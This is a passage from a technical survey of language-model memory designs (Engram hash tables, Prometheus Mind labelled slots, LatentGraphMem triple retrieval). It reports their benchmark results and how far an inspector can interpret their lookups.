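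DeepSeek compared a 27-billion-parameter Engram model with a model that had no table but used the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. Engram scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU and 5.0 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. When DeepSeek switched the table off, the model kept 29% of its performance on TriviaQA and 93% on one reading test. Much of its factual recall therefore seems to depend on the table, although the model might also have done badly because it never trained without it.

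Of the systems in this section, Engram has the lookups that are easiest to explain. Anyone with the text and the hash functions can calculate the addresses, and training doesn't change them. Each address depends only on the last few tokens, so it can't carry a hidden judgement about the rest of the question. The gate could still carry one, because it depends on a hidden state that may reflect the whole text. The stored vectors are also unreadable, and different phrases may share an address. Engram uses several hash functions so that two phrases are unlikely to share all their addresses, but changing one vector could still affect an unrelated phrase.

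A stored vector can also have a known meaning by design. *Prometheus Mind* (Wind, 2026) added a memory to a frozen 4-billion-parameter model, with labelled slots such as a person's profession or city. Wind first trained a network to turn stored answers into vectors, but it worked for all the training facts and none of the new ones. Wind then used the vectors that the frozen model already had for producing each word in its vocabulary. The vector for "chef" makes the model more likely to write "chef", and an inspector can look up which word it stands for.

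This is a small experiment by one researcher, and the system retrieved the right fact in only 57.6% of 132 test cases. Success was 94.4% on clearly worded inputs and 19.4% on difficult ones. Wind also found that training all 11 added networks together gave nearly random performance, while training them separately worked, but says this was not a controlled comparison. The approach suits short answers better than passages, whose meaning can't be reduced to a single word.

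### Choosing with vectors and writing out the result

LatentGraphMem uses vectors to select which facts to retrieve, but gives the reader only text. *Implicit Graph, Explicit Retrieval* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which is designed for questions about very long documents. A trained component called the builder processes the document in overlapping chunks and extracts facts as triples, each made up of two entities and the relation between them. It merges duplicates, limits the total number of triples and gives each one an embedding.

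When a question arrives, a retriever encodes it as a vector *v* and scores each triple's embedding $u_i$:

$$s_i=v^\top W u_i$$

The learned matrix *W* lets the retriever weigh combinations of positions in the two embeddings. The system writes out the highest-scoring triples as text and gives them to a frozen reader along with the question. The reader doesn't receive the original document. Training adjusts the builder first, then the retriever, then both together, using only the frozen reader's success at predicting the answer.

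With Qwen3-8B as the reader, LatentGraphMem averaged 63.3% accuracy over three question sets, compared with 54.7% when the same reader received the original document, up to its length limit. But LatentGraphMem scored lower on word overlap with the reference answers, at 49.7 against 52.6. An ordinary retrieval baseline scored 16.4% on accuracy but 43.7 on overlap, so the accuracy measure may favour certain styles of answer. This makes the results weak evidence that this kind of memory beats ordinary retrieval.

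LatentGraphMem's triples are useful for inspection mainly because they are written before the answer and the reader gets all its information about the document from them. An inspector can edit a triple and see whether the output changes. Editing LatentRAG's translated query would have no effect, because the search has already used the vectors.

An inspector still needs to compare each triple with the document, because the builder writes the triples rather than quoting them. It learned to write whatever helps the frozen reader, and a triple that distorts the document could still lead to a correct answer. The builder doesn't see the question, which limits its ability to tailor a triple to a particular answer. Merging facts from different chunks makes the comparison harder unless the system records where each fact came from. The selected triples also don't show why the retriever left others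 out, since it scores them using unreadable embeddings.
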